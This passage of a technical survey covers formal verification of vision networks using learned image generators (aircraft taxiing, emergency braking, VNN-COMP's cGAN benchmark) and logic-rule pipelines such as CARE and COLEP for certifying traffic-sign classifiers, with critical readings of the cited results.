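The search reduced BEVDet's precision to zero, although the detector had seemed resilient to random changes in earlier studies. This result is firm evidence of a weakness because anyone can apply the same changes and rerun the detector. PolarFormer was the most robust of the ten detectors, but only against the settings the search tried.

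## Learned image generators as models of the scene

Skid marks, changes of light and different models of car are hard to describe with a formula, and a fixed 3D map can't vary them. If engineers can collect enough pictures of these variations, they can train a neural network to generate similar images and use that network as the domain model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway.

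### From the aircraft's position to a picture

The aircraft is a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe its state: the crosstrack position $p$, which is its distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error $\theta$, which is the angle in degrees between its nose and the runway. A network estimates both from the camera image, and the controller then sets the steering angle

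$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

where the hats mark the estimates. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

The network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. A verifier could easily handle a range for each of the 128 pixels, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with an image generator that has four inputs. Two are $p$ and $\theta$. The other two are latent variables with no assigned meaning, which the generator learns to use for whatever else varies among the images. Here that is mainly the position along the runway, which determines whether a centre-line dash is in view.

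The generator was trained on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all taken on the same 200-metre stretch of runway. It is half of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The other half, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The network is conditional because both halves also receive the aircraft's state, so the generator has to produce the view from that position.

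This first generator was convolutional, but most verifiers at the time needed fully connected layers with ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller replacement with four hidden layers of 256 units. One was trained to fool the discriminator, as before, but it seemed to produce only views that fell between the dashes of the centre line, a common failure called mode collapse. They used the other version, which was trained mainly to copy the large generator's images and whose pictures matched the real ones much better.

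Katz and colleagues then joined the generator to the controller's network, so the verifier has only four inputs to deal with.

### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it ends up near the centre. Both properties depend on a long series of images and steering commands, so bounding the network's output once is not enough.

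They let $p$ range from −11 to 11 metres and $\theta$ from −30 to 30 degrees, and cut each range into 128 equal parts. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall. For each cell, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce anywhere in the cell, for any values of the latent variables. It uses symbolic propagation and keeps splitting the input range until the bounds are within 0.0001 of the true extremes. The equations of motion

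$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

then give the range of positions and headings that the aircraft can reach next. Here $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $L$ the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres. Every cell that overlaps the range is a possible successor.

The runway ends 10 metres from the centre line, so all cells beyond that count as failures. The analysis works backwards from these cells and marks every cell that might lead to a failure. The unmarked cells are safe. From any position on the runway, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway lie near its edge, where the aircraft is pointing outwards and probably has no time to turn.

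For the second property, the analysis works forwards from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) modified the analysis in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. With one steering command per second, they found that 90% of the state space was safe. Cells beyond the runway's edge make up 9% of the full grid, so the 90% probably refers only to cells on the runway. Otherwise nearly every cell at the edge would have to be safe too, including those where the aircraft points outwards.

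The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the result is more cautious than necessary because the proof also covers sequences in which consecutive images could not come from the same stretch of runway. However, Katz and colleagues verified only latent values from −0.8 to 0.8, a narrower range than the −1 to 1 used in training, because the generator often produced images with unnatural artefacts near the ends of the training range.

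### How much of the real scene the generator can draw

The proof applies only to images that the generator can draw. To estimate how many real ones that includes, Katz and colleagues took each training image $o_i$, with its known state $s_i$, and looked for the latent values $z$ that bring the generator closest to it:

$$d_i = \min_z \lVert G(z, s_i) - o_i \rVert$$

A verifier can also solve this problem, so $d_i$ is the distance to the truly closest image, not just the closest one a search found. The recall at distance $r$ is the share of training images with $d_i \le r$.

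Katz and colleagues publish recall as a curve over all distances rather than as a single value. The generator that learned by copying has the better curve, with most distances smaller and closer together. Its worst match is an image near the edge of the state space, in which the runway's edge line is at a slightly wrong angle. The worst match from the generator with mode collapse is missing large parts of the centre-line dashes. The metric therefore detects when a generator leaves out a common feature of the scene.

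Such a test cannot prove that nothing is missing, though. If 10,000 new images were chosen at random and every one had a close match, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of images lack one. A controller that uses one image per second could still receive an unmatched image about once an hour. The actual test is weaker because it uses the images on which the generator trained. Those images also come from a simulator and from 200 metres of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and other times of day to future work.

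A generated image that closely matches the real one can still differ from it. At a distance of 1, for example, all 128 pixels could be off by about 23 grey levels. The verifier has proved what the controller does with the generated image, but the controller might react differently to the real one unless the proof allows for the difference.

### Keeping the link between state and steering

Much of the looseness in the taxiing proof comes from how it combines the steering bounds with the equations of motion. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two sources of this looseness and reduced both in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

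The original analysis computes a range for the steering angle, then treats it as independent of the heading. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5 degrees, and the network estimates both values perfectly. The steering angle is then $-0.44\,\theta$, which lies between −0.22 and 0 degrees. At this speed, holding a small steering angle for one second changes the heading by about the same angle, so the new heading error is $\theta - 0.44\,\theta = 0.56\,\theta$, which lies between 0 and 0.28 degrees. The original analysis instead adds the two ranges and gets −0.22 to 0.5 degrees. The upper end combines the largest heading error with no steering, a combination this controller never produces. As with a brightness shift, the bound is loose because the method ignores a variable that both quantities depend on.

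Cai and colleagues keep that variable by including the equations of motion in the analysis. They first added the equations to the network as an extra layer and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the combined network. This failed because the initial rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then used nnenum, which computes the exact output of a ReLU network as a collection of star sets, and replaced the equations with a linear approximation that has a proven error bound.

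The grid is the other source of looseness, because after each step the analysis rounds the reachable set up to whole cells and starts the next step from all of them. Cai and colleagues reduced this looseness by chaining two control steps into one larger network and rounding only after the second step.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Machine time |
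|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Motion included, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Motion included, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The two-step method cuts the final set by 64%, though it takes 77 times as long as the one-step method. The improvement makes little difference on the standard grid, where the original analysis already shows that the aircraft converges towards the centre, but it matters when the problem is a little harder. With cells twice as wide and twice as tall, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a controller that had trained for less time, the original analysis failed and both new methods succeeded.

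### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues also applied the method to emergency braking, with larger networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The generator produces an image of a stopped car from its distance and four latent variables. The controller estimates the distance from the image and combines it with the speed to choose a braking force. The moving car has to stop before it reaches the stopped one. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

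Here the grid causes most of the imprecision. A car 60 metres away, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, travels at most 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but a cell is 60 cm long. If the car starts at the near end of its cell, it can just enter the next one. The analysis then has to allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including at the near end, so it can enter another cell in the following step. After 99 steps, or about 5 seconds, the analysis can't rule out a crash, although the car has moved at most 1.5 metres.

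The table gives the number of cells in each category for the convolutional controller. The unsafe cells are those where a simulation with generated images ended in a crash.

| Control rate | Unsafe | Proved safe, one step | Two steps | Three steps | Undecided after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
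| 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20, but the percentages in the main text confirm this order.) A controller that reacts less often is slightly more dangerous but far easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. Choosing the control rate by the number of proved cells would therefore select the most dangerous of the three controllers.

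The braking proofs cover very little variety in the scene. The generator was trained on four latent values drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw has about a four-in-a-billion chance of having all four values in that range. The proofs therefore apply to practically one stopped car on one road in one light, seen from different distances. In the taxiing study, the verified range contains 64% of the latent values used in training.

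ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried removing the control step so that the aircraft steers continuously. In each cell, they replaced the joined network with a linear formula plus an error margin, then analyzed the result with a tool for continuous motion. With fixed steps, the safe share fell from 90% at one command per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. With continuous steering, it was 84%.

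However, they estimated the margins from samples and then tried to prove them with alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum. The tools could neither prove nor disprove the margins for about 80% of the cells, even when alpha-beta-CROWN had 12 hours, and a few of the other cells had counterexamples. Widening the margins by 10% changed the figure only to 83%, which suggests that the margins are not far off, but neither figure is a proof. The unsolved queries led to LinearizeNN, another benchmark in the annual verification competition.

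### The distance benchmark

The same research group contributed the competition's cGAN benchmark, which already appears in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Its generator takes the same five inputs as the braking generator. Kaulen and colleagues describe the complete network, in which the generator passes its image to a discriminator that scores how real the image looks and estimates the distance. The networks are convolutional or transformer-based, generate images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

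Each query gives small ranges for the five inputs, and the estimated distance has to stay within a slightly wider range centred on the same value as the range for the requested distance. For example, if the requested distance lies between 19.9 and 20.1 metres, the estimate might have to lie between 19.5 and 20.5. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, NNV and nnenum entered this benchmark.

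The benchmark is a good test of whether a tool can bound a generator, since even the largest network has only five inputs. It is weaker evidence about road safety, because the discriminator was trained with the generator and the two can share an error. If the generator drew every car slightly too small and the discriminator had learned to match those images to the intended distances, the query would still pass. A separately trained distance estimator would make the result more useful.

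### Verifying from the features onwards

A generator that produces better images usually needs more layers, and the verifier has to bound all of them. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured this extra computation and proposed a way to avoid it. LVM stands for latent-variable model, here a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of latent values, and the decoder, which acts as the generator, turns such a list back into an image.

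Their main type of query starts from two pictures that differ in one respect, such as a face looking left and the same face looking right. The encoder turns both into latent values, and the perturbation set is the line segment between them. The obvious way to verify this is to pass the segment through the decoder and then the classifier, as Katz and colleagues did with their generator.

Hanspal and Lomuscio instead split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features, and late layers, which turn the features into an answer. They attach a small invertible layer to the features and train it as the last part of the encoder. To verify the line, they run this layer backwards, from latent values to features, and pass the result through the late layers. Verification therefore doesn't involve the decoder or the early layers, though the decoder is still needed for training and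 for turning counterexamples into pictures.

The table shows results for 100 queries on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. FID is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better.

| Design | Activations to bound | FID | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 7 s |
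| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22 s |
| ResNet decoder | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| From features, 32 latent variables | 64 | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| From features, 392 latent variables | 1,300 | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The first three rows show how quickly verification becomes too computationally demanding as the generator improves. The verifier could not complete any proofs with the ResNet decoder, which generates the most realistic faces.

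Moving from the small decoder to the features raises the number of proofs from 61 to 99. Tighter bounds can't explain this, because the verifier decided every query with the small decoder, and 39 of them had counterexamples. The two designs verify different sets, one of decoded faces, whose blur alone might confuse the classifier, and one of features. In the smallest design, only 64 activations of the classifier and the added layer are left to verify.

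The feature-based proof has the advantage that it holds exactly for any real photograph whose latent values lie in the verified set, with no error from an imperfect decoder. An engineer can check whether they do by running the encoder once. But a line is infinitely thin, so a real picture of a half-turned head will almost never lie on it. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that the distances between such in-between pictures and the line were mostly small compared with those in an untrained model, but not zero. A box around the latent values would have room for real pictures, but when Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent variables vary at once, they could prove fewer than 10% of the queries, even with a range of only ±0.01.

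The same problem occurs in reverse with counterexamples, some of which no longer fool the complete classifier after decoding. Only 34% of those for faces still did, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for pictures of clothing. A short search starting from the failed ones raised these figures to 100% for faces, 92% for traffic signs and 96% for clothing.

Hanspal and Lomuscio proved 96 of 100 queries on traffic signs seen at different angles for a ResNet-18, a much larger network than the traffic-sign classifier for which the homography method certified nothing. The comparison is unfair because the homography method had to account for every pixel at every angle and for every layer of the network. The feature-based method also proved 94 of 100 queries on 3D models of furniture and other objects, rendered from different viewpoints.

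### What the generator leaves out

A generator is most useful for changes that a formula can't describe, but nobody can check that it covers all of them. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder can't produce some variation, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is robust to it. For example, with the runway generator that had mode collapse, a verifier could have proved properties of the controller without ever testing it on a view of a centre-line dash.

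A learned image generator is more likely to omit rare objects than common ones. If a pedestrian appears in one of 10,000 training images, a generator that never draws pedestrians loses at most 0.01 percentage points of recall. If the training images show only an empty runway, omitting pedestrians doesn't reduce recall. Adding pedestrians to the training data would help, but the generator would then need latent variables for their position and appearance, and each variable makes the input range harder to split.

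Hanspal and Lomuscio expect their method to extend to other domains, though none of their five datasets is medical. In a medical scan, the generator could omit a small lesion. Suppose the lesion is 6 pixels across, or about 28 pixels in area, and differs from the surrounding tissue by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A generated scan that omits only the lesion is then at a distance of $0.2\sqrt{28} \approx 1.1$ from the real one. Brightening an entire 512 by 512 pixel scan by one grey level gives a distance of 2.0, so the scan without the lesion would count as a better match than the brightened one under the recall metric. Measuring the distance only within the lesion, on scans where a radiologist has marked one, would catch this error.

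## Traffic-sign rules that combine the bounds of several classifiers

Traffic signs follow published designs, so we can know that a stop sign is octagonal without modelling cameras or light. Using this rule, a strong bound from a classifier that recognises octagons can make up for a weak bound from one that recognises stop signs. The perturbation set is still a generic ball, in this case one that limits the Euclidean length of the change.

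Yang, Zhao and colleagues call such a system a sensing-reasoning pipeline in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2022). In the sensing part, each neural network gives the probability of one statement about the image, such as "this is a stop sign" or "the border is an octagon". The reasoning part is a Markov logic network, a probability model built from weighted rules, which corrects these probabilities.

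Certification starts with a separate interval for each classifier. Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing, but they average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting votes. If the average is $g$ and the noise level is $\sigma$, then under any perturbation of length up to $C$ the average stays between

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) - \frac{C}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) + \frac{C}{\sigma}\right)$$

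With $g = 0.95$ and both $C$ and $\sigma$ at 0.25, the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.996. The next step is to find the lowest probability the rule model can return for the correct sign when each classifier's output can lie anywhere in its interval. If this lowest probability is above 0.5, the answer is certified.

### Two classifiers and one rule

Suppose the stop-sign classifier has a certified lower probability of 0.35, which is too low for a certificate on its own, and the octagon classifier has one of 0.80. A rule multiplies the weight of agreeing answers, both yes or both no, by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. At the lower ends of the two intervals, the four combinations have these weights:

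| Stop sign? | Octagon? | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 | 2.07 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No | Yes | 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 | 0.52 |
| No | No | 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13 | 0.96 |

With the rule applied, the weights add up to 3.62, and the two "stop" rows contribute 2.14 of that. The combined probability of "stop" is therefore 0.59, which is enough for a certificate.

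This is a valid lower bound only if no other point in the two intervals gives a lower result. Let $s$ be the stop-sign probability and $o$ the octagon probability. The odds of "stop" after the rule are

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1 + 6.39\,o}{7.39 - 6.39\,o}$$

The first fraction grows with $s$. The second grows with $o$, because a larger $o$ raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Reducing either probability therefore reduces the odds, so the worst case occurs when both probabilities are at their lower bounds.

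The second fraction equals 1 when $o$ is 0.5, so the rule helps only if the octagon classifier's lower bound is above 0.5. To lift 0.35 past 0.5, that bound has to be at least 0.70.

### The direction of the rule

Unlike the two-way rule in this example, "a stop sign is octagonal" only penalises the combination of a stop sign with no octagon, so it can never make "stop" more likely. With the same numbers and the same factor of $e^2$, it lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.35 to 0.31. The converse, "an octagonal sign is a stop sign", raises it to 0.64. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of rule preventive and the second permissive. Using both, each with a factor of $e^2$, gives the same result as the agreement rule.

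Yang and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a stop-sign classifier whose lower bound rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Their two rules are that a stop sign implies an octagon and that the word "STOP" implies a stop sign. The octagon rule can only reduce the bound, so the whole increase must come from the detector for the word.

### Why exact inference becomes expensive

Two true-or-false statements have four combinations of answers, and each additional statement doubles that number. Yang and colleagues use 12 types of German traffic sign and 13 attributes, which gives 25 statements and about 34 million combinations. Some sets of rules allow shortcuts, but for Markov logic networks in general the calculation is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

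Yang and colleagues prove that certifying such a model's robustness is no easier than estimating its probabilities, since a fast method for deciding whether the model is robust could be used repeatedly to estimate them.

Having many rules also makes the worst case harder to find. A higher octagon probability supports "stop" but counts against "yield", and in longer chains of rules the direction of the effect can depend on the other classifiers. With all other probabilities fixed, the answer still moves in only one direction as a single probability rises. The worst case therefore lies at some combination of interval endpoints, but 25 intervals also have 34 million such combinations.

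Yang and colleagues avoid checking them all by treating the corrected probability as the total weight of the combinations that include "stop" divided by the total weight of all combinations. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately is quick, but it allows the same classifier to have a different value in each, which loses coupling in the same way as interval propagation.

In the stop-sign example, suppose the intervals end at 0.9 for the stop sign and 0.95 for the octagon. Yang and colleagues represent each classifier by its odds, $p/(1-p)$. Dividing the lowest numerator by the highest denominator then gives a lower bound of 0.013, far below the true minimum of 0.59.

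Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, but it can greatly change their separate bounds. Dividing both by the product of the two classifiers' odds first raises the bound to 0.576. The algorithm searches for factors that work well, and any factor gives a valid bound as long as the separate minimum and maximum are correct.

Some of the bounds could be invalid if the code follows the published formula. The algorithm uses a shortcut to choose between the ends of an interval. This shortcut works if the factors depend on changes in log-odds, but the published formula uses changes in probability, so the shortcut can give the wrong end.

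The method also needs exact values for both totals, which Yang and colleagues assume are available. Certification took 5.39 seconds per traffic-sign image.

### An improvement that sampling cannot explain

The table compares the pipeline with a smoothed classifier that uses no rules. Each figure is the certified accuracy, in per cent, at the best of three noise levels (0.12, 0.25 and 0.50).

| Radius | Without rules | With rules |
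|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| 0.25 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.50 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Yang and colleagues also stress a much larger improvement at the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.12$. The classifier without rules certifies nothing at a radius of 0.50 or 1.00, while the pipeline certifies 73.2% at 0.50 and 24.2% at 1.00. They attribute the zeros to a loose statistical test in ordinary smoothing.

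But the attribute classifiers use the same noise and have the same limits. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, even if a classifier is completely certain on every copy, its average output can only be shown to be at least about 0.9999. At a radius of 1.00, the formula then gives a lower bound of about 0.000003. The interval for every statement runs from almost 0 to almost 1, so the intervals for a stop sign also contain the outputs that a yield sign would produce, and no rule can separate the two signs using these intervals.

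One possible explanation is that the calculation used the sampled averages directly, without allowing for sampling error. A very confident network's average can round to exactly 1, and the formula then gives an infinite radius. If that happened, it could also account for part of the smaller gains in the table.

### How CARE approximates the rules

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces exact inference with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the edges of a graph. Each statement is a node, and edges connect the statements that appear in the same rule. The running time grows with the number of edges instead of the number of combinations.

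Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the graph network to produce probabilities close to those of the rule model and to match the correct labels. The second adjusts the rule weights to fit the graph network's predictions. To keep this manageable, CARE approximates the joint distribution by treating the statements as independent, which is called a mean-field approximation.

Kang and colleagues object that this kind of approximation introduces errors into the reasoning. Such errors would be dangerous for Yang and colleagues' method. If the inference were off by 0.1, the true value could be 0.49 when the calculated lower bound is 0.59.

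CARE's certificate doesn't have this weakness, because Zhang and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the whole pipeline. Each vote is the graph network's final answer on one noisy copy of the input. The certificate is valid even if the graph network approximates the rules badly, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it satisfies the rules.

### Results on German traffic signs

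CARE's traffic-sign system has a main classifier for the same 12 types of sign, 20 attribute classifiers and 58 rules. Zhang and colleagues certified 486 test images at 99.9% confidence, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Every copy passes through all 21 classifiers, so one certificate takes about 2.1 million classifier runs, not counting the graph network.

CARE was compared with several systems that have no rules. The ensemble combines six classifiers. The multi-task classifier learns to predict a sign's attributes as well as its type. Consistency training teaches a classifier to give similar answers to different noisy copies of an image, and the CARE results below use a main classifier trained this way. All figures are certified accuracy in per cent.

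| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius | Plain smoothing | Ensemble | Multi-task | Consistency | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 51.9 |

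When each method uses its best noise level at every radius, CARE leads the best alternative by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, or at most about seven images. Even this comparison slightly favours CARE, because its best result is selected from three ways of training the main classifier as well as three noise levels.

Ordinary differences in training can matter more than the rules. Yang and colleagues used the same network design and the same 12 types of sign as the CARE experiments. At a radius of 0.50, their pipeline with rules reached 75.5%, while plain smoothing without rules reached 78.6% in the CARE experiments. At a radius of 1.00, plain smoothing reached 61.7% in the study by Yang and colleagues and 53.3% in the later CARE experiments.

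### More rules or more classifiers?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of rules on photographs of 50 animal species, not on traffic signs. They picked attribute classifiers at random and kept only the rules that involve them. With $\sigma = 1.00$ and a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy rose steadily:

| Attribute classifiers | None | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | All 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
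| Certified accuracy | 22.8% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 49.0% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

The CARE paper says that CARE beats the baselines with only 10 attribute classifiers, but it beats only some of them. Consistency training alone reached 36.0% at the same noise level and radius.

The gains are much larger than for traffic signs, perhaps because the animal classifier had more room to improve and the animals have more attributes. But each step in this test adds both classifiers and rules, so the test can't show which of them helps.

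A better test kept all the classifiers and replaced the graph network with a simple linear classifier. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.8, certified accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 67.4% for CARE with the same main classifier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning part is necessary. However, at this noise level, the linear classifier and the multi-task classifier have identical results at every radius and the same average certified radius. Such an exact match is unlikely for two different systems, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The graph network is also more flexible than a linear classifier and trains on the correct labels, so its advantage may not come from the rules. Training it with the same edges but meaningless rules would show how much the rules contribute.

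### Sets of labels instead of a single answer

COLEP applies the same idea to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one answer. With a chosen coverage of 90%, the set contains the correct label in at least 90% of cases on average. This guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can break that assumption. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the coverage when an attacker can change each image by a limited Euclidean distance.

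COLEP calculates the rule model's probabilities with probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of sums and products that give an exact answer in one pass. A circuit is fast only if it is small, and one that lists every combination of answers is no smaller than the original sum. COLEP can also divide the rules among several circuits, for example one for shape and one for colour, and average their results, weighted by how often each circuit is right. Each circuit is exact for its own rules, but the average isn't the same as exact inference over all the rules.

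Kang and colleagues report significantly higher certified coverage than earlier methods on three datasets, including German traffic signs. They also prove that COLEP has better coverage and accuracy than a single classifier if the attribute classifiers are useful enough. But coverage is an average over many images, and a car still has to decide what to do when the prediction set for an image contains both "stop" and "speed limit 50".

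### How strong should a rule be?

The certificate in the worked example holds only if the rule's weight gives agreement a factor above 3, so $e^2$ is enough but 2 is not. Even an infinitely strong rule would raise the lower bound only to 0.68, because the octagon classifier is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues set the weights by hand, although they note that the weights can be learned. CARE learns them during training. This choice affects which answer the finished system gives, but not whether the certificate is valid for that system.

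An example from Kang and colleagues shows how hard this choice is. An attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the main classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, while the octagon classifier correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. The preventive rule with weight $w$ changes the probability of "stop" to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,e^w + 0.9}$$

With $w = 2$, the probability is 0.55, so the system still outputs "stop". The output changes only if $e^w$ is above 9, which means $w$ is above about 2.2. With $w = 3$, the probability falls to 0.31.

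If leaves hide the corners of a real stop sign, the main classifier may again give 0.9 and the octagon classifier 0. The rule model then receives the same two numbers as for the attacked speed-limit sign, so any weight that corrects the attacked sign also rejects the real stop sign. Telling the two cases apart requires further evidence, such as the output of a detector for the word "STOP".

Damage can also make the rule more useful. If stickers cover the word but leave the outline visible, the octagon classifier can support a main classifier whose confidence has dropped.

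### Signs outside the rule book

A rule that holds for every sign in the dataset can fail for other signs on the road. CARE treats an attribute as proof of a sign type if only one of the 12 types has it, so a right arrow is proof of a "keep right" sign. Germany also has a "turn right" sign with a right arrow, which isn't among the 12, and adding it would make the rule false.

Foreign signs cause a similar problem. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards. CARE's list also treats an inverted triangle as proof of a single sign, presumably "yield", so the rules would push the system away from the correct answer. The system could even certify that its answer stays "yield" under every small change to the picture's pixels.

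Certified accuracy can't reveal these errors, because every test image shows one of the 12 sign types the rules were written for. Testing the rules would require images of damaged, covered and foreign signs, and a separate count of the cases where a rule turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### When the classifiers fail together

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to fool many classifiers at once in a way that satisfies the rules. As evidence, they attacked animal classifiers one at a time and found that this changed the predictions of only a few of the others. But an attacker who knows the system would target all of them together.

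They tried such a joint attack on pictures of five-letter words and report that CARE remained much more robust than the baselines. For traffic signs, the reported attack targeted only the main classifier, which should favour CARE, yet its lead over the best baseline was only 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

The certificates remain true when classifiers fail together, as long as the pixel changes stay within the certified radius. Yang and colleagues assume that every classifier can reach its worst value at the same time, and CARE runs all of its classifiers on the same noisy image. Classifiers that fail together get smaller certificates. Yang and colleagues' bound may be too cautious, because the same pixel changes might not push all the classifiers to their worst values.

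Mud, glare and motion blur can change an image by far more than the certified radius and affect every classifier applied to it. The rule model does not account for this shared cause of error. Suppose the stop-sign classifier gives a blurred sign a probability of 0.6 and the octagon classifier gives it 0.8. The agreement rule combines them into 0.80, as if the octagon classifier's output were separate evidence. If both classifiers are responding to the same smear of red, the octagon output adds no information and the probability should have stayed at 0.6.

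Using different sensors or a map could reduce this shared error. A laser scanner can measure a sign's outline even when glare hides it from the camera. A map can record that a junction has a stop sign, although it may be out of date. Another camera classifier trained on the same pictures is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

### What a medical version would need

None of these three studies tests its rules on medical images. A medical version could link a tumour detector to a network that outlines organs through the rule that a kidney tumour lies in or on a kidney. The smoothing methods for segmentation could supply the intervals, but a rule about location would have to relate thousands of voxel labels rather than 20 attributes.

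Anatomy also has more exceptions than a catalogue of road signs. Surgeons usually place a transplanted kidney in the pelvis and often leave the patient's own kidneys in place. A rule that each person has two kidneys, one on either side of the spine, would then penalize a correct outline of the transplanted kidney. Such patients are rare in most collections of scans, so the rule could raise average certified accuracy while worsening results for them.

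## How far the domain model may be wrong

A formula for fog or camera motion can fail for a real picture, just as the two-kidney rule fails for a transplant patient. A verifier can't detect such a failure, because all it proves is a conditional statement. If $y$ is the image that the camera or scanner records, the certificate has the form

$$y \in \{\, G(x_0, k) : k \in K \,\} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network's output for } y \text{ is safe}$$

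The proof shows that the guarantee holds if $y$ lies in the modelled set. Only measurements can show whether $y$ does lie in that set. A guarantee over an L-infinity ball is conditional in the same way, with the ball in place of the modelled set.

The condition is also specific to one original image, $x_0$, so proofs for 100 test images cover only altered versions of those images and don't extend to new images that a car's camera captures on the road.

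### How the condition can fail

The formula may be wrong, so that no value of $k$ reproduces the recorded image. For example, a cubic bias field can't reproduce the edge of a shadow, and a learned image generator can't draw an object it never learned.

The parameter range may be wrong even if the formula is right. Stuart and Duggirala's kidney proofs cover a darkening of 50 to 51 units, so they don't apply to a scan that beam hardening darkens by 40. A range that is too wide is less harmful because the certificate stays valid, but the certificate is harder to obtain, and some counterexamples may never occur in practice.

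Finally, several effects may occur together when the model contains only one of them. For example, separate certificates for haze and camera yaw don't cover images with both.

### An allowance for model error

Engineers can repair a slightly wrong formula by enlarging the perturbation set. Suppose they know that the true image differs from the nearest modelled image by at most $\eta$ at every pixel. The set to certify is then

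$$\{\, G(x_0, k) + e \;:\; k \in K,\ |e_i| \le \eta \text{ for every pixel } i \,\}$$

One way to cover it reuses the existing proof. Let $m_0$ be the proven lower bound on the margin over the original set. Let $L$ be a sensitivity constant, meaning that anywhere in the enlarged set, changing every pixel by at most $\delta$ changes the margin by at most $L\delta$. The margin of the true image is then at least $m_0 - L\eta$, so the certificate survives if

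$$m_0 > L\eta$$

With $m_0 = 0.8$ and $L = 40$, it survives any model error below 0.02, or about five grey levels out of 255.

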